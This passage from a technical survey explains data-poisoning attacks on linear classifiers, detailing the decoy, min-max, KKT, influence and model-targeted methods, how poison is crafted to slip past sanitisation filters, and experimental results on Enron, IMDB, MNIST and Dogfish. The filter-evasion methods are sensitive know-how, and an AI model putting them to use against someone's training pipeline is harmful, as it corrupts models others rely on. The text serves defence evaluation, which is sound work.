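With 3% poison, the basic search settles on the point (−8.5, −3.3) with label +1 and its mirror image with label −1. The table compares these points with poison at (−6.2, −6.95) and its mirror image, which the filter also accepts.

| | Basic search | Poison at (−6.2, −6.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | (1, 0.37) | (1, −1.04) |
| Loss of each poisoned point | 10.7 | 0 |
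| Clean loss | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Combined loss | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Clean points misclassified | 0% | 10% |

Poison at (−6.2, −6.95) makes the model misclassify the whole minority group. A search for the highest combined loss misses this point because its combined loss is only about half that of the point the search selects.

### Decoy parameters

Koh and colleagues direct the search by choosing a weight vector in advance, the decoy parameters θ_d. A good decoy has a high test error and a low loss on the clean training data. The clean loss must be low because training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, and a few percent of poison can change that total only by a limited amount. In the example, the decoy (1, −1) misclassifies the minority group and has a clean loss of 0.2. The decoy (−1, −1) misclassifies everything, but its clean loss is 2 and the attacker would need at least 14% poison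 to reach it.

The attacker finds a decoy as follows:

1. Train a model on the clean data, giving weights θ_c.
2. Select the test points whose loss under θ_c is above a threshold.
3. Flip their labels, make several copies of each, and add them to the clean data.
4. Train on this mixture. The resulting weights are the decoy.

The attacker never submits the flipped points to the defender, so they don't have to pass a filter and can outnumber the εn points the attacker is allowed to add. In the example, the attacker can reach (1, −1) by adding two flipped copies for every clean minority point.

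Training on flipped test points pushes the test error up. A short argument explains why the clean loss may still be low. Let there be n clean points and m flipped ones, and ignore the penalty on the weights. The decoy minimises the total loss on the mixture, so its total is no higher than that of θ_c. Because the decoy's loss on the flipped points cannot be negative,

(clean loss of θ_d) ≤ (clean loss of θ_c) + (m/n) × (loss of θ_c on the flipped points).

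The last term is small if the clean model already fitted the selected points badly. A test point with a margin of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5, and flipping its label reduces that to 0.5. A point with a margin of 2 has no loss before flipping and a loss of 3 afterwards. Flipping points that the clean model misclassifies therefore keeps the term smallest. These points cannot raise the test error themselves, because the model already gets them wrong. The extra errors must come from points with small positive margins, which a lower threshold brings in, and from other points that resemble the flipped ones.

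When describing their experiments, Koh and colleagues define the selection rule by the loss after flipping, but the argument for a low clean loss depends on the rule above.

The attacker doesn't know in advance which threshold or number of copies will work best, so they try many. For Enron, Koh and colleagues combined 11 thresholds with 9 numbers of copies, from 1 to 33, into 99 candidates. They dropped any candidate with both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48. They then built an attack for each and kept the most harmful.

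The procedure ignores filters, so it can produce decoys that no feasible poison can reach. Even so, Koh and colleagues found that aiming at an unreachable decoy with a very high test error sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching one with a modest test error.

### The improved min-max attack

The improved attack keeps the basic algorithm but adds a condition to the search. In each round the attacker finds the point that

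maximises ℓ(θ; x, y) over feasible points with ℓ(θ_d; x, y) ≤ τ,

where ℓ is the loss of a single point, θ the current weights and τ a fixed threshold. The attacker then adjusts the weights a little, as in the basic version, and repeats. The points from an initial burn-in period, when the weights are still poorly trained, do not go into the attack.

A point with a high loss under the current weights pulls the model away from them, and if the point also has a low loss under the decoy, the model can fit it by moving towards the decoy, which has a high test error. The low loss under the decoy also protects the poison from the loss filter, because the defender's model should end up close to the decoy. The attacker deals with the other four filters as before, through constraints and concentration.

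For the hinge loss, the decoy condition is yθ_d·x ≥ 1 − τ. This constraint is linear in x, so adding it to a convex search for the worst point keeps the search convex.

Koh and colleagues set τ to 0.25 in all their experiments. In the two-feature example with the decoy (1, −1), this rules out the basic attack's point (−8.5, −3.3), because its loss under the decoy is 6.2. The worst remaining point stays at about (−6.2, −6.95) as the second weight falls from 1 to −1. Once the model has fitted the poison, the minority group has the highest loss. A 5% loss filter would then discard about half of that group and none of the poison.

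The extra condition narrows the certificate. In the basic algorithm, the lowest value of U(θ) is an upper bound on the training loss that any feasible attack can force. In the improved version, the bound covers only attacks whose points meet the decoy condition.

### The KKT attack

Once the attacker has a decoy, they no longer have to solve a bilevel problem. The defender's objective is convex, so training will produce the decoy if the total gradient there is zero. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which use such gradients to describe the minimum of an optimisation problem.

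Let g be the average gradient of the clean loss at the decoy. The attacker places a fraction ε₊ of poison at x₊ with label +1 and a fraction ε₋ at x₋ with label −1, where ε₊ + ε₋ = ε. If both locations have a margin of at most 1 under the decoy, their hinge-loss gradients are −x₊ and +x₋, and the attacker needs

g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ_d = 0.

The decoy is fixed, so g and λθ_d are known vectors. The feasible set may not contain an exact solution, so the attacker minimises the squared length of the left-hand side.

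This problem is convex once the attacker fixes the fractions ε₊ and ε₋. The left-hand side is then linear in the unknown locations, and the squared length of a linear expression is convex. If the fractions were also unknown, the products ε₊x₊ and ε₋x₋ would make the problem non-convex. Koh and colleagues therefore try seven splits, from all the poison in one class to all of it in the other. With 48 decoys, this gives 336 convex problems for Enron. They train a model on each result and keep the attack with the highest test error. To evade the loss filter, they also limit each location's loss under the decoy.

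In the two-feature example, the clean gradient at (1, −1) has a second component of −0.1, which comes from the misclassified minority group. If the attacker gives all the poison the label +1, 3% of it cancels this at a second coordinate of −3.3. The point (−2.3, −3.3) has a margin of 1 under the decoy and lies only 4.7 from its centroid, less than half the permitted distance. (The majority group, also at a margin of 1, balances the other component.)

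Because the balance is exact, the second weight would return to 1 if the filter removed even a few of these points. Poison at (−6.2, −6.95) exerts about twice the necessary pull, so it would still work if the defender removed almost half of it. On real data, which has many different points, the weight would usually change more gradually.

The KKT attack is very fast because it avoids the second-derivative calculations of the influence attack and can be solved with ordinary convex solvers. It also suits an attacker who wants one particular set of weights, as in Mei and Zhu's formulation, since those weights can serve directly as the decoy. However, the problem is no longer convex with logistic regression, because a point's effect on the gradient depends on its margin, which makes the gradient nonlinear in x.

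### The influence attack

In the influence attack, which needs no decoy, the attacker follows Biggio and colleagues (2012) in moving poisoned points step by step in the direction that most increases the test loss. After each step, the attacker projects any point outside the feasible set back onto it.

Since a poisoned point x affects the test loss L only through the trained weights θ̂, the chain rule splits the effect into two parts:

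∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂θ̂)(∂θ̂/∂x) = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x).

The vector g_test is the average gradient of the test loss at θ̂. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training objective and describes how sharply it curves in each direction. The last factor describes how moving x changes the pull of that point on the weights. After such a change, the weights shift until the total gradient is zero again. They shift further in directions where the objective is flat than where it is steep, which is why the inverse of H appears. (The formula omits a constant factor that affects only the length of the step.)

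For a point with positive hinge loss, the last factor is −y times the identity matrix. The best direction is yH⁻¹g_test, which is the same for all such points with the same label. Spreading the poisoned points out therefore doesn't strengthen the attack here, which fits the two-location theorem.

Koh and colleagues place the poisoned points at one location per class. They choose the proportions to match random label flipping, in which more of the flipped points come from the larger class. About 70% of the clean Enron messages are legitimate, so about 87 of the 124 poisoned ones are labelled spam.

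Every step of the attack requires retraining the model, calculating with H⁻¹ and projecting onto the feasible set. The Hessian, H, has 26 million entries for Enron and about 8 billion for IMDB. Koh and colleagues avoid writing it out by using a method that uses only products of H with vectors, but they still found the attack too slow for IMDB.

The search can also get stuck at a position that is better than those nearby but far from the best. The hinge loss makes this worse because it is made up of straight lines, which create flat stretches like the one in the one-dimensional example. In the two-feature example, moving 3% poison with label +1 from (0, −1) to (0, −3) leaves the second weight at 1.

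Koh and colleagues therefore replace the hinge loss with a smooth curve,

δ log(1 + exp((1 − yθ·x)/δ)),

which approaches the hinge loss as δ shrinks. With δ = 0.1, the second weight falls from 1.08 to 0.96 and then 0.78 as the poison moves from (0, −1) to (0, −2) and (0, −3). The gradient now points the right way. Smoothing removes flat stretches like this one, but a search can still end at a poor local optimum.

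The attacker also has no good way to include the loss filter in this search. If the poison needed a low loss under the current weights at every step, it could hardly move them. A decoy avoids this problem because the attacker then knows roughly where the weights will end up.

### The model-targeted attack

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, also start from a target classifier, which they find with the decoy procedure. They then add poisoned points one at a time:

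1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison collected so far.
2. Find the point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target by the largest amount.
3. Add that point to the poison and repeat.

Maximising the difference combines the two conditions of the improved min-max attack in one quantity. The attacker does not have to fix the number of points beforehand and can stop when the model is close enough to the target. Adding two copies in each round roughly halved the running time on MNIST-1-7 and barely changed the result.

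The largest loss difference also measures the distance between the current model and the target. Suya and colleagues prove that after T poisoned points this distance is at most

(α(T) + C)/(κT).

Here C is how much the target's total clean loss, including the penalty, exceeds the clean model's, and κ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. The term α(T) is the regret of an online learner that always uses the weights with the lowest total loss so far, which is what retraining after every added point does. For a convex loss with bounded gradients and a strongly convex penalty, α(T) grows only like log T, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/T.

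The proof resembles the regret argument behind the 2017 certificate. In every round, the attacker picks the point on which the learner does worst compared with the target. If the difference stayed large, the regret would grow in proportion to T, which contradicts the logarithmic limit on regret. The guarantee applies only to the best model among the T rounds, and only to targets that training could produce from some dataset.

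### How many points does a target require?

Suya and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of poisoned points. Training will produce the target θ_d only if no other weights have a lower total loss on the poisoned data. Take any rival weights θ with a lower loss on the clean data. Each poisoned point can reduce the rival's advantage by at most the largest loss difference between the two models. Ignoring the penalty terms, the attacker therefore needs at least

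(total clean loss of θ_d − total clean loss of θ) / max over points of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_d; x, y)]

points. Every rival gives a valid limit, and the highest one is the most informative. The attacker can use the models from step 1 of the attack as rivals.

In the two-feature example, the clean weights (1, 1) have an advantage of 0.2n over the decoy (1, −1). Points that pass the filter have a loss difference of at most 14.1, so the attacker needs at least 1.4% poison. Slightly more than that is enough if the attacker puts it at about (−6.1, −7.1). For the decoy (−1, −1), the advantage is 2n and the minimum is the 14% mentioned earlier. A tighter filter would lower the largest loss difference and raise both minimums.

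### The measured comparison with the KKT attack

Suya and colleagues compared their attack with the KKT attack, using the same targets and the same number of poisoned points for both. They did not use a filter, so the results measure how well each attack reaches a target, not how well it evades detection. The table gives the test error after poisoning for the most ambitious target on each image dataset.

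| Model and dataset | Intended error | Points added | Lower limit | KKT attack | Model-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST-1-7 | 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| SVM, Dogfish | 30% | 169 | 83 | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| Logistic regression, MNIST-1-7 | 15% | 3,907 | not available | 2.9% | 12.9% |
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 30% | 181 | not available | 0.5% | 27.5% |

For SVMs, the two attacks ended up about equally harmful, and the KKT attack did somewhat better on MNIST-1-7. But its harm grew less steadily as points were added. With 80% of the poisoning points in that comparison, it caused an error of only 1.7%, against 7.3% for the model-targeted attack. Suya and colleagues think this is because the KKT attack is designed to produce the target classifier exactly, which may be impossible with the points available.

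On logistic regression, the KKT attack mostly failed because its problem is no longer convex. In the Dogfish test, the poisoned model even made fewer errors than the clean one, which had an error rate of 1.5%. The model-targeted attack also has to solve a non-convex problem, finding the largest loss difference, but an approximate solution was good enough. Computing the lower limit requires the exact maximum, which is why the table has gaps.

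On MNIST-1-7, the 6,192 poisoned points are 48% of the clean training set. The lower limit of 4,904 points means that no attack could have produced nearly the same model with less than 38%. On Dogfish, the 169 poisoned points are 9% of the clean set and about twice the lower limit, so a more efficient attack may exist.

In another test, on census records, the attacker wanted an SVM to classify a chosen group of low-income people as high-income. The model-targeted attack reduced accuracy on each of three groups to 0.5% or less, while the KKT attack left it between 7% and 20%. The model-targeted attack used only 12% to 16% more points than the lower limit.

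The choice of target model matters as much as the method of reaching it. The decoy procedure selects points with a high loss under the clean model. Suya and colleagues instead updated that model during the procedure, which gave targets with a similar test error but a lower clean loss. On MNIST-1-7, for a target with about 11% test error, this reduced the total clean loss from 4,941 to 3,233 and the number of points needed from 5,810 to 2,432. The convergence bound predicts such a reduction because C is smaller.

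With a target of this improved kind, the model-targeted attack also beat the basic min-max attack on MNIST-1-7, causing 15.7% test error at 30% poison, compared with 7.1%. This result is weak evidence of how the attacks compare on filtered data, because Suya and colleagues removed the filter constraints from the min-max attack. They also clipped its pixel values to the permitted range after choosing the points, which may have weakened it, and they did not test the improved min-max attack, which uses decoys.

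### What each attack needs

All four attacks require the clean training data and knowledge of how the defender trains. Their other requirements differ.

| Attack | Mathematical conditions | Target needed | Test data | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Smooth loss, convex feasible set | No | Any | Impractical |
| KKT | Hinge loss and convex feasible set for a convex problem | Yes | Any | Impractical |
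| Improved min-max | Convex loss, a way to find the worst point | Yes | Must resemble training data | Yes |
| Model-targeted | Convex loss and strongly convex penalty for the guarantee | Yes | Any, through the choice of target | Yes in principle |

The improved min-max attack uses the training loss as a substitute for the test loss, so it needs similar training and test data and suits only indiscriminate attacks. The influence attack can use any test set, including a few chosen emails, and the KKT and model-targeted attacks can aim for any classifier that makes the desired mistakes.

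The number of classes matters because the influence and KKT attacks require choosing how much poison to put at each location. With two locations, dividing the poison into sixths gives the seven splits above. With ten classes, a multi-class SVM may need 90 locations, and the same division gives about 870 million combinations. The min-max and model-targeted attacks choose a label for each new point as they go, so they don't have to search these combinations. Koh and colleagues ran the min-max attack on all ten MNIST digits, while Suya and colleagues tested only two-class problems.

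The min-max attack also works with the widest range of filters. The feasible set can be discrete or non-convex, as long as the attacker can still find the worst point in it. The influence attack's projection and the KKT attack's convex solver both require a convex set.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) returns to the full bilevel problem. Like the KKT attack, its method replaces training with the condition that the total gradient is zero, but it keeps the weights as unknowns, so the attacker needs no decoy. The attacker faces no filter, fixes the number of poisoned points and their labels, and chooses features between 0 and 1 to maximise the clean training loss.

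The zero-gradient condition for logistic regression is non-convex because it contains an S-shaped function of the margin. Costa and colleagues replace this function with a new variable and a convex inequality that only the correct value satisfies. After a further change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are products of two unknowns whose limits are known. A general-purpose solver can then search for the best attack while calculating an upper bound on what any attack could achieve.

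Across eight datasets, attacks found by local optimisation made predictions worse in most cases. The new formulation gave much tighter upper bounds than the direct one within the same time limit, but it was still difficult to prove that an attack was the best possible. Costa and colleagues chose not to restrict their attacker to two locations. The two-location theorem allows fractional copies, so it does not guarantee the same result with a fixed whole number of points in each class.

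According to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), heuristic attacks such as Cinà and colleagues' Beta Poisoning are appealing because the bilevel problem takes a lot of computation to solve.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who knows that the model is linear but not its loss or training procedure, and who can only flip labels. The four attacks above would not work as designed for this attacker, because each uses the loss to choose its points. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Its attack objective balances damage against the risk of detection.

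## What did tests on image and text datasets find?

In 2018, Koh and colleagues ran the influence, KKT and improved min-max attacks against the L2, slab, loss, singular-value and nearest-neighbour filters. On the Enron emails, the best of these attacks used 3% poisoned data to raise an SVM's test error from 2.9% to at least 23.7% under every filter. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the same share of poisoned data made almost no difference.

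### How the tests worked

Each test had four steps:

1. The attacker built one set of poisoned points, designed to pass all five filters. The poisoned fraction ε ranged from 0.5% to 3% for the influence attack and was 3% for the other two.
2. The defender fitted one filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned points, discarded the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trained an SVM on the rest.
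3. The researchers repeated step 2 with each of the other four filters.
4. They took the lowest of the five test errors as the attack's result.

The last step favours the defender, who in effect sees all five outcomes and picks the filter that worked best against that attack. For example, an attack that causes 25% error under four filters and 5% under the fifth is scored as 5%. The defender also benefits because the attacker controls so little of the data and doesn't try to trick the filter into discarding useful clean points.

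Other choices favour the attacker, who knows the clean training data, the test set, the loss function and the regularisation strength λ. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation on clean data, which means training on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. A real defender would have to choose it using a mix of clean and poisoned data. Using only clean data prevents the poison from affecting the choice of λ, but Koh and colleagues note that knowing λ in advance may give the attacker an advantage.

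The defender also never used two filters together, although a real one could. If each of the five filters caught a different tenth of the poison, any one alone would leave 90% of it, but all five together would leave only half. The attacker designed the poison to pass every filter, so a combination might catch little more than the best single filter, but the researchers did not test this. A combination would also remove more clean data, up to 25% of each class if the five filters discard different points.

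### The results

The table gives the lowest test error over the filters, and the time each attack took to reach 17% error on Enron.

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned fraction | Error before | Error after | Time to 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Influence | 3% | 2.9% | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| Enron | KKT | 3% | 2.9% | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Enron | Min-max | 3% | 2.9% | 23.7% | 28 minutes |
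| IMDB | KKT | 3% | 11.9% | 27.8% | – |
| IMDB | Min-max | 3% | 11.9% | 29.2% | – |
| Dogfish | Influence | 1% | 1.3% | 5% | – |
| Dogfish | Influence | 3% | 1.3% | 8% | – |
| MNIST-1-7 | Influence | up to 3% | 0.7% | little change | – |
| MNIST, all ten digits | Min-max | 3% | 7.5% | 13.7% | – |

The paper gives three error rates for the influence attack on Enron at ε = 3%. The 18.3% in the table is for an attacker who plans against filters fitted to the clean data. If the attacker re-fits the filters to the poisoned data during the search, the error is 21% in the text and 23% in a figure caption. These two numbers should agree, and the paper does not explain why they differ. The KKT and min-max attackers did not re-fit, so 18.3% is the right number to compare with their results. With re-fitting, the influence attack's error comes close to theirs.

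The Enron test set has 1,035 emails. An SVM trained on clean data misclassifies about 30 of them, and about 245 after the min-max attack adds 124 messages to the training data. Roughly 30% of the emails are spam, so a classifier that labeled every email legitimate would make about 310 mistakes. The attack removes about three quarters of the SVM's advantage over that baseline.

The KKT and min-max results on Enron differ by only about 12 test emails, and the random rounding of word counts changes the outcome from run to run, so the table does not show which attack is stronger. On IMDB, the min-max attack used 750 poisoned reviews to cause more than 4,300 extra errors on the 25,000 test reviews, about 350 more than the KKT attack.

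On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, Koh and colleagues tested only the influence attack, with re-fitting. It was the least effective of the three attacks on Enron, so its failure on MNIST-1-7 would be limited evidence by itself. The 2017 certificates, which cover every attack of a given size, are better evidence. On Dogfish, the 8% error means that 48 of 600 test images were misclassified, up from about 8 images.

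The full MNIST set was more vulnerable than the pair of digits. The attacker added 1,800 points to 60,000 images of all ten digits and nearly doubled the error of a multi-class SVM. The paper reports an error of 15.2% under the L2 filter and 13.7% under the loss filter.

The researchers timed the attacks on two processor cores, measuring the error under the L2 filter. The influence attack also used a graphics processor, yet the KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to finish its first decoy, which already gave an error of 23.0%, well above 17%. On IMDB, which was too large for the influence attack, the researchers used only 18 decoys to save time.

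### What each filter contributed

To measure how much a filter restrains the attacker, the researchers have to let the attacker ignore it and see how much the error rises. The error with the filter in place does not show this. Under the L2 filter, for example, most of the poison survives because the attacker has kept it inside the permitted radius, but that constraint may still have prevented a far more harmful attack.

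The L2 filter matters most in this test because only it stops the attacker from placing points arbitrarily far away. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, which mattered most where the error was already low. With 1% poison and no slab filter, the influence attack reached 4% error on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. With the slab filter, it barely affected MNIST-1-7 and reached 5% on Dogfish.

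On Enron, the loss filter lowered the error the influence attack caused by a few points. This attack relied on concentrated points to pass the filter, without the explicit constraint that the KKT and min-max attacks use. Rounding the word counts sometimes stopped this from working.

Koh and colleagues report that their attacks would have been just as effective if the defender had never considered the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters. Concentrating the poisoned points is enough to pass both.

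### What each part of the attacks contributed

The researchers also removed parts of the attacks to see which ones mattered. They ran all these tests on the Enron dataset, where the improved attacks raised test error to between 18.3% and 23.7%.

The basic influence attack never raised the error above 10%. It is essentially the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues, with an added step that moves each point back inside the L2 and slab limits. It moves every poisoned point separately, so the points end up far apart and look like outliers. It also lacks the improved attack's smoothed hinge loss and the constraint that allows for rounding. Removing only the rounding constraint from the improved attack lowered the error by a few percentage points, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

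The basic min-max attack reached only 10.0% with the improved rounding and repeated points, and did worse without them. Its poisoned points had a high loss, so the loss filter removed enough of them to defeat the attack. Adding decoy parameters raised the result to 23.7%. The threshold on the decoy loss did not need careful tuning, since other values gave similar results.

Label flipping was the least effective attack. The researchers adapted an older method called alfa, which looks for points that the clean model fits badly and the poisoned model fits well. They made the attack easier by letting it copy emails from the test set and by using only the L2 filter. With 3% poison, it still raised the error by only about 2 percentage points, while the improved attacks raised it by 15 to 20 points against all five filters.

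An attacker who can only choose labels therefore seems much less dangerous to a filtered classifier than one who can also choose features. This experiment does not cover attackers who control an email's content but not its label, as is the case for many spammers.

### When the attacker has the wrong information

A real attacker may not know how the defender trains the model. To simulate this, Koh and colleagues built each attack for an SVM with λ = 0.09, trained to the exact minimum of its objective. They then changed the defender's settings without adjusting the attacks.

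In one test, the defender stopped after a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example and may not reach the minimum loss. In another, the defender used logistic loss instead of hinge loss. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

The L2 and slab scores do not depend on the trained weights, so these changes do not affect which points those two filters remove. To pass the loss filter, the attacker has to predict the model used to compute its scores and choose points that this model will fit well. If the prediction is wrong, points meant to have a low loss can end up among the 5% with the highest loss. For example, a defender who stops training after one pass may stop before the model has fully fitted the poison.

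Koh and colleagues recommend that attackers allow for this by requiring a lower loss under the decoy, but they did not test how much error an attack built this way would cause. It is therefore too early to treat an unexpected loss function as a defence, particularly since the attacker may find out which one the defender uses.

Later tests on Enron withheld the test set from the attacker, who instead aimed for a high error on the clean training data. All three attacks still worked, but less well. The error fell from 18.3% to 10.9% under the influence attack, from about 22.5% to 16.5% under the KKT attack, and from 23.7% to 19.0% under the min-max attack. The influence attack probably lost the most because it adjusts its points directly to the test examples, while the other two use the test set mainly to construct decoys.

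### Why stronger regularisation can help the attacker

In another test, the defender varied the regularisation strength λ from 0.009 to 0.9 while the attacker still planned for 0.09. Under the L2 filter, stronger regularisation generally raised test error. The poisoned points and the filter stayed the same, so the change in error came from training. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, while the min-max attack caused 22%.

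Stronger regularisation made the attacks more damaging, even though the damage bound εR/λ shrinks as λ grows. Koh and colleagues explain that a strongly regularised model has less freedom to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it may fit some of the clean data badly, which raises the test error. They also conclude that the attacks do not rely on overfitting, because if they did, stronger regularisation should have weakened them.

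A variation on the earlier two-feature example illustrates the explanation. The clean points are the same, with a majority at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a 10% minority at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The attacker adds 3% poison at (0.5, −4) with label +1 and at (−0.5, 4) with label −1.

| λ | Weights after training | Loss of each poisoned point | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (10, 1) | 0 | 0% |
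| 0.01 | (1.26, −0.09) | 0 | 10% |
| 0.09 | (1, −0.125) | 0 | 10% |

Without poison, all three settings give the weights (1, 1) and no errors. With poison, the model can still classify every point correctly by using the much longer weight vector (10, 1). The penalty on that vector is only 0.05 at λ = 0.001, but it rises to 0.5 at λ = 0.01. Misclassifying the whole minority group adds only about 0.11 to the loss, so the model trained at λ = 0.01 misclassifies that group. The loss filter would not help in that case, because the poison has no loss and the minority group has the highest.

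The results on Enron are harder to interpret than this example. The researchers chose λ = 0.09 because it worked best on clean data, so some of the rise at higher values may come from the penalty itself. At lower values, the influence attack may have weakened partly because its points were tailored to λ = 0.09. Reducing λ also does not reliably protect the defender, since the min-max attack reached 22% at the weakest setting.

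Stronger regularisation can make the loss filter more effective, because it changes the model so that the filter catches points it would otherwise have missed. But the min-max attack at first became more harmful under the loss filter as λ rose above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect that its fixed limit on the decoy loss gave it a larger safety margin than the KKT attack's limit, which depends on the range of losses in the data. The influence attack had no such limit.

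In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis and colleagues found the opposite relationship. Their gradient-based attacks on image classifiers did more harm when the defender used less regularisation. The attacker faced no filter, and the training sets were small, with 500 images for a pair of MNIST digits. Small training sets make overfitting more likely, but they may not be the main reason the results disagree, because 500 images of 784 pixels each give 0.64 training points per feature, not far below the 0.81 for Enron. The attacks and the type of data also differed, so neither result supports a general rule about how much regularisation a defender should use.

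### What a sound evaluation needs

The most important requirement for testing a filter is an attacker who knows about the filter and plans for it. On Enron, the same five filters limited the error to about 10% against the basic attacks but allowed more than 23% against the min-max attack with decoys. A defender who had tried only the basic attacks would have greatly overestimated the protection. An evaluator should also retest after any change that seems to help the defender, such as switching to logistic loss, using an attacker who knows about the change.

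The evaluation should report the classifier's test error as well as how many poisoned points the filter catches. The detection rate alone can mislead, because some attacks still work after the filter removes almost half of the poisoned points, while others fail after losing a few. The evaluation should also report the filtered model's error without an attack, because a filter could appear robust while discarding clean examples that the classifier needs.

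Filters also need to be tested on more than one dataset. The L2 and slab filters would have looked dependable if tested only on MNIST-1-7, and nearly useless if tested only on IMDB. For attacks that involve random rounding, several runs would show whether a difference of one percentage point could be due to chance. The 2018 experiments meet most of these requirements, but they don't establish how well the filters work in combination.

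*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) takes a narrower approach. It proposes four detectors for Cinà and colleagues' Beta Poisoning. The poisoned points in that attack lie close together, near the centre of the opposite class, and the detectors look for these characteristics:

- The first flags points that are unusually close to their nearest neighbours, the reverse of the nearest-neighbour filter in the 2018 tests.
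- The second compares the most common label among a point's nearest neighbours with the most common label in a group twice as large.
- The third looks for a tight cluster near the centre of the opposite class.
- The fourth uses a distance threshold to find points near that centre.

The first and fourth detectors found all the poison in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and flagged no clean points. The clustering detector was perfect on MNIST and nearly so on CIFAR-10. The detector that compares labels did somewhat worse, mainly because it also flagged clean points.

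A detector that scores perfectly against Beta Poisoning leaves the defender with exactly the clean data to train on. That score does not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who spreads the poisoned points out or moves them away from the centre. In the 900-feature example, spreading the points far enough to pass a close-neighbour rule removed most of the damage. Such a rule might therefore remain useful against an informed attacker, but confirming this would require testing it against attacks designed to evade it.

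*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) limits its scope to comparing two attacks. It leaves defences, optimised poisoning, attackers with partial knowledge and checks on the data before training for later work. The paper does not test a filter, but its results can serve as a baseline for undefended models.

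## Why are some datasets much harder to poison than others?

In the 2018 tests, 3% poisoned data raised the error on Enron about eightfold but barely changed the error on MNIST-1-7. The MNIST-1-7 images might be inherently resistant, or the attacks might be poorly suited to them. To find out, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks on the same datasets with ε = 3% and no filter. The attacker only had to keep each feature within a permitted range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.

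They added Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person has a high income, and two more pairs of digits. They also made an easier version of Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean SVM's decision boundary. The four attacks mostly did about the same damage on any one dataset. The table gives the result of the most harmful attack on each dataset, with increases in percentage points.

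| Dataset | Base error, SVM | Increase, SVM | Increase, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 |

A dataset's base error does not predict how much damage poisoning does. Adult has by far the highest base error but is barely affected, while the filtered version of Enron has the lowest and is affected most.

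The test error on Dogfish alone would exaggerate the harm to new images. With 600 test images and 2,048 features, an attacker who knows the test set can tailor the poison to those particular images. At ε = 3%, the attacks raised the test error to 31.8% but the error on the clean training images only to 6.5%. The researchers therefore took both sets into account.

The attacks are also not optimal. On Enron, several of them did less harm as ε increased. An optimal attack would never do this, because an attacker can draw any extra points from the existing mixture of clean and poisoned data, which leaves the trained model unchanged. A better attack might therefore still succeed on the digits, and more experiments with the same four attacks could not rule that out.

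### The best attack on a single feature

Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack for a simplified case. The data have one feature, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. Poisoned points must lie between −u and u. The classifier has a weight of +1 or −1 and a constant term that sets the boundary's position.

The best attack needs to place poisoned points at no more than two locations, the ends −u and u of the permitted range. Points at each end get the label of the opposite side, which is +1 at −u and −1 at u.

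If the poison is strong enough, the weight changes sign and the classifier misclassifies almost every clean point. Suppose the class means are −5 and +5 and σ is 1. With the correct sign, the clean data have almost no loss. With the wrong sign, a typical clean point has margin −5 and loss 6. The poison adds ε(1 + u) to the loss with the correct sign and nothing to the loss with the wrong one, so the sign changes when ε(1 + u) reaches about 6. For u = 20, this takes 29% poison. With only 3% poison, u would have to be at least 199.

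If the sign does not change, the attacker can only move the boundary, and the best way to do that here is to put all the poison at one end. Each poisoned point pushes the boundary equally hard, however far away it is. Clean points with a margin below 1 push back, and the boundary stops when such points in the class it approaches outnumber such points in the other class by a share ε of the clean data. The points pushing back include every point the boundary has passed, so if the classes are far apart, the error cannot rise much above ε.

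The following table applies their formula to class means of −5 and +5, with u = 20 and ε = 0.03.

| σ | Clean error | Distance the boundary moves | Error after the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | 0.5 | 16.0% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 2.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.04% | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| 1 | almost 0 | 2.4 | 0.3% |

The final error falls steadily as the classes become tighter, which supports the conclusion that well-separated classes are more robust. But the error that the attack adds rises from 0.1 points at σ = 5 to 0.6 at σ = 1.5, then drops to 0.3 at σ = 1. The theory therefore predicts the total error better than it predicts the error the attack adds.

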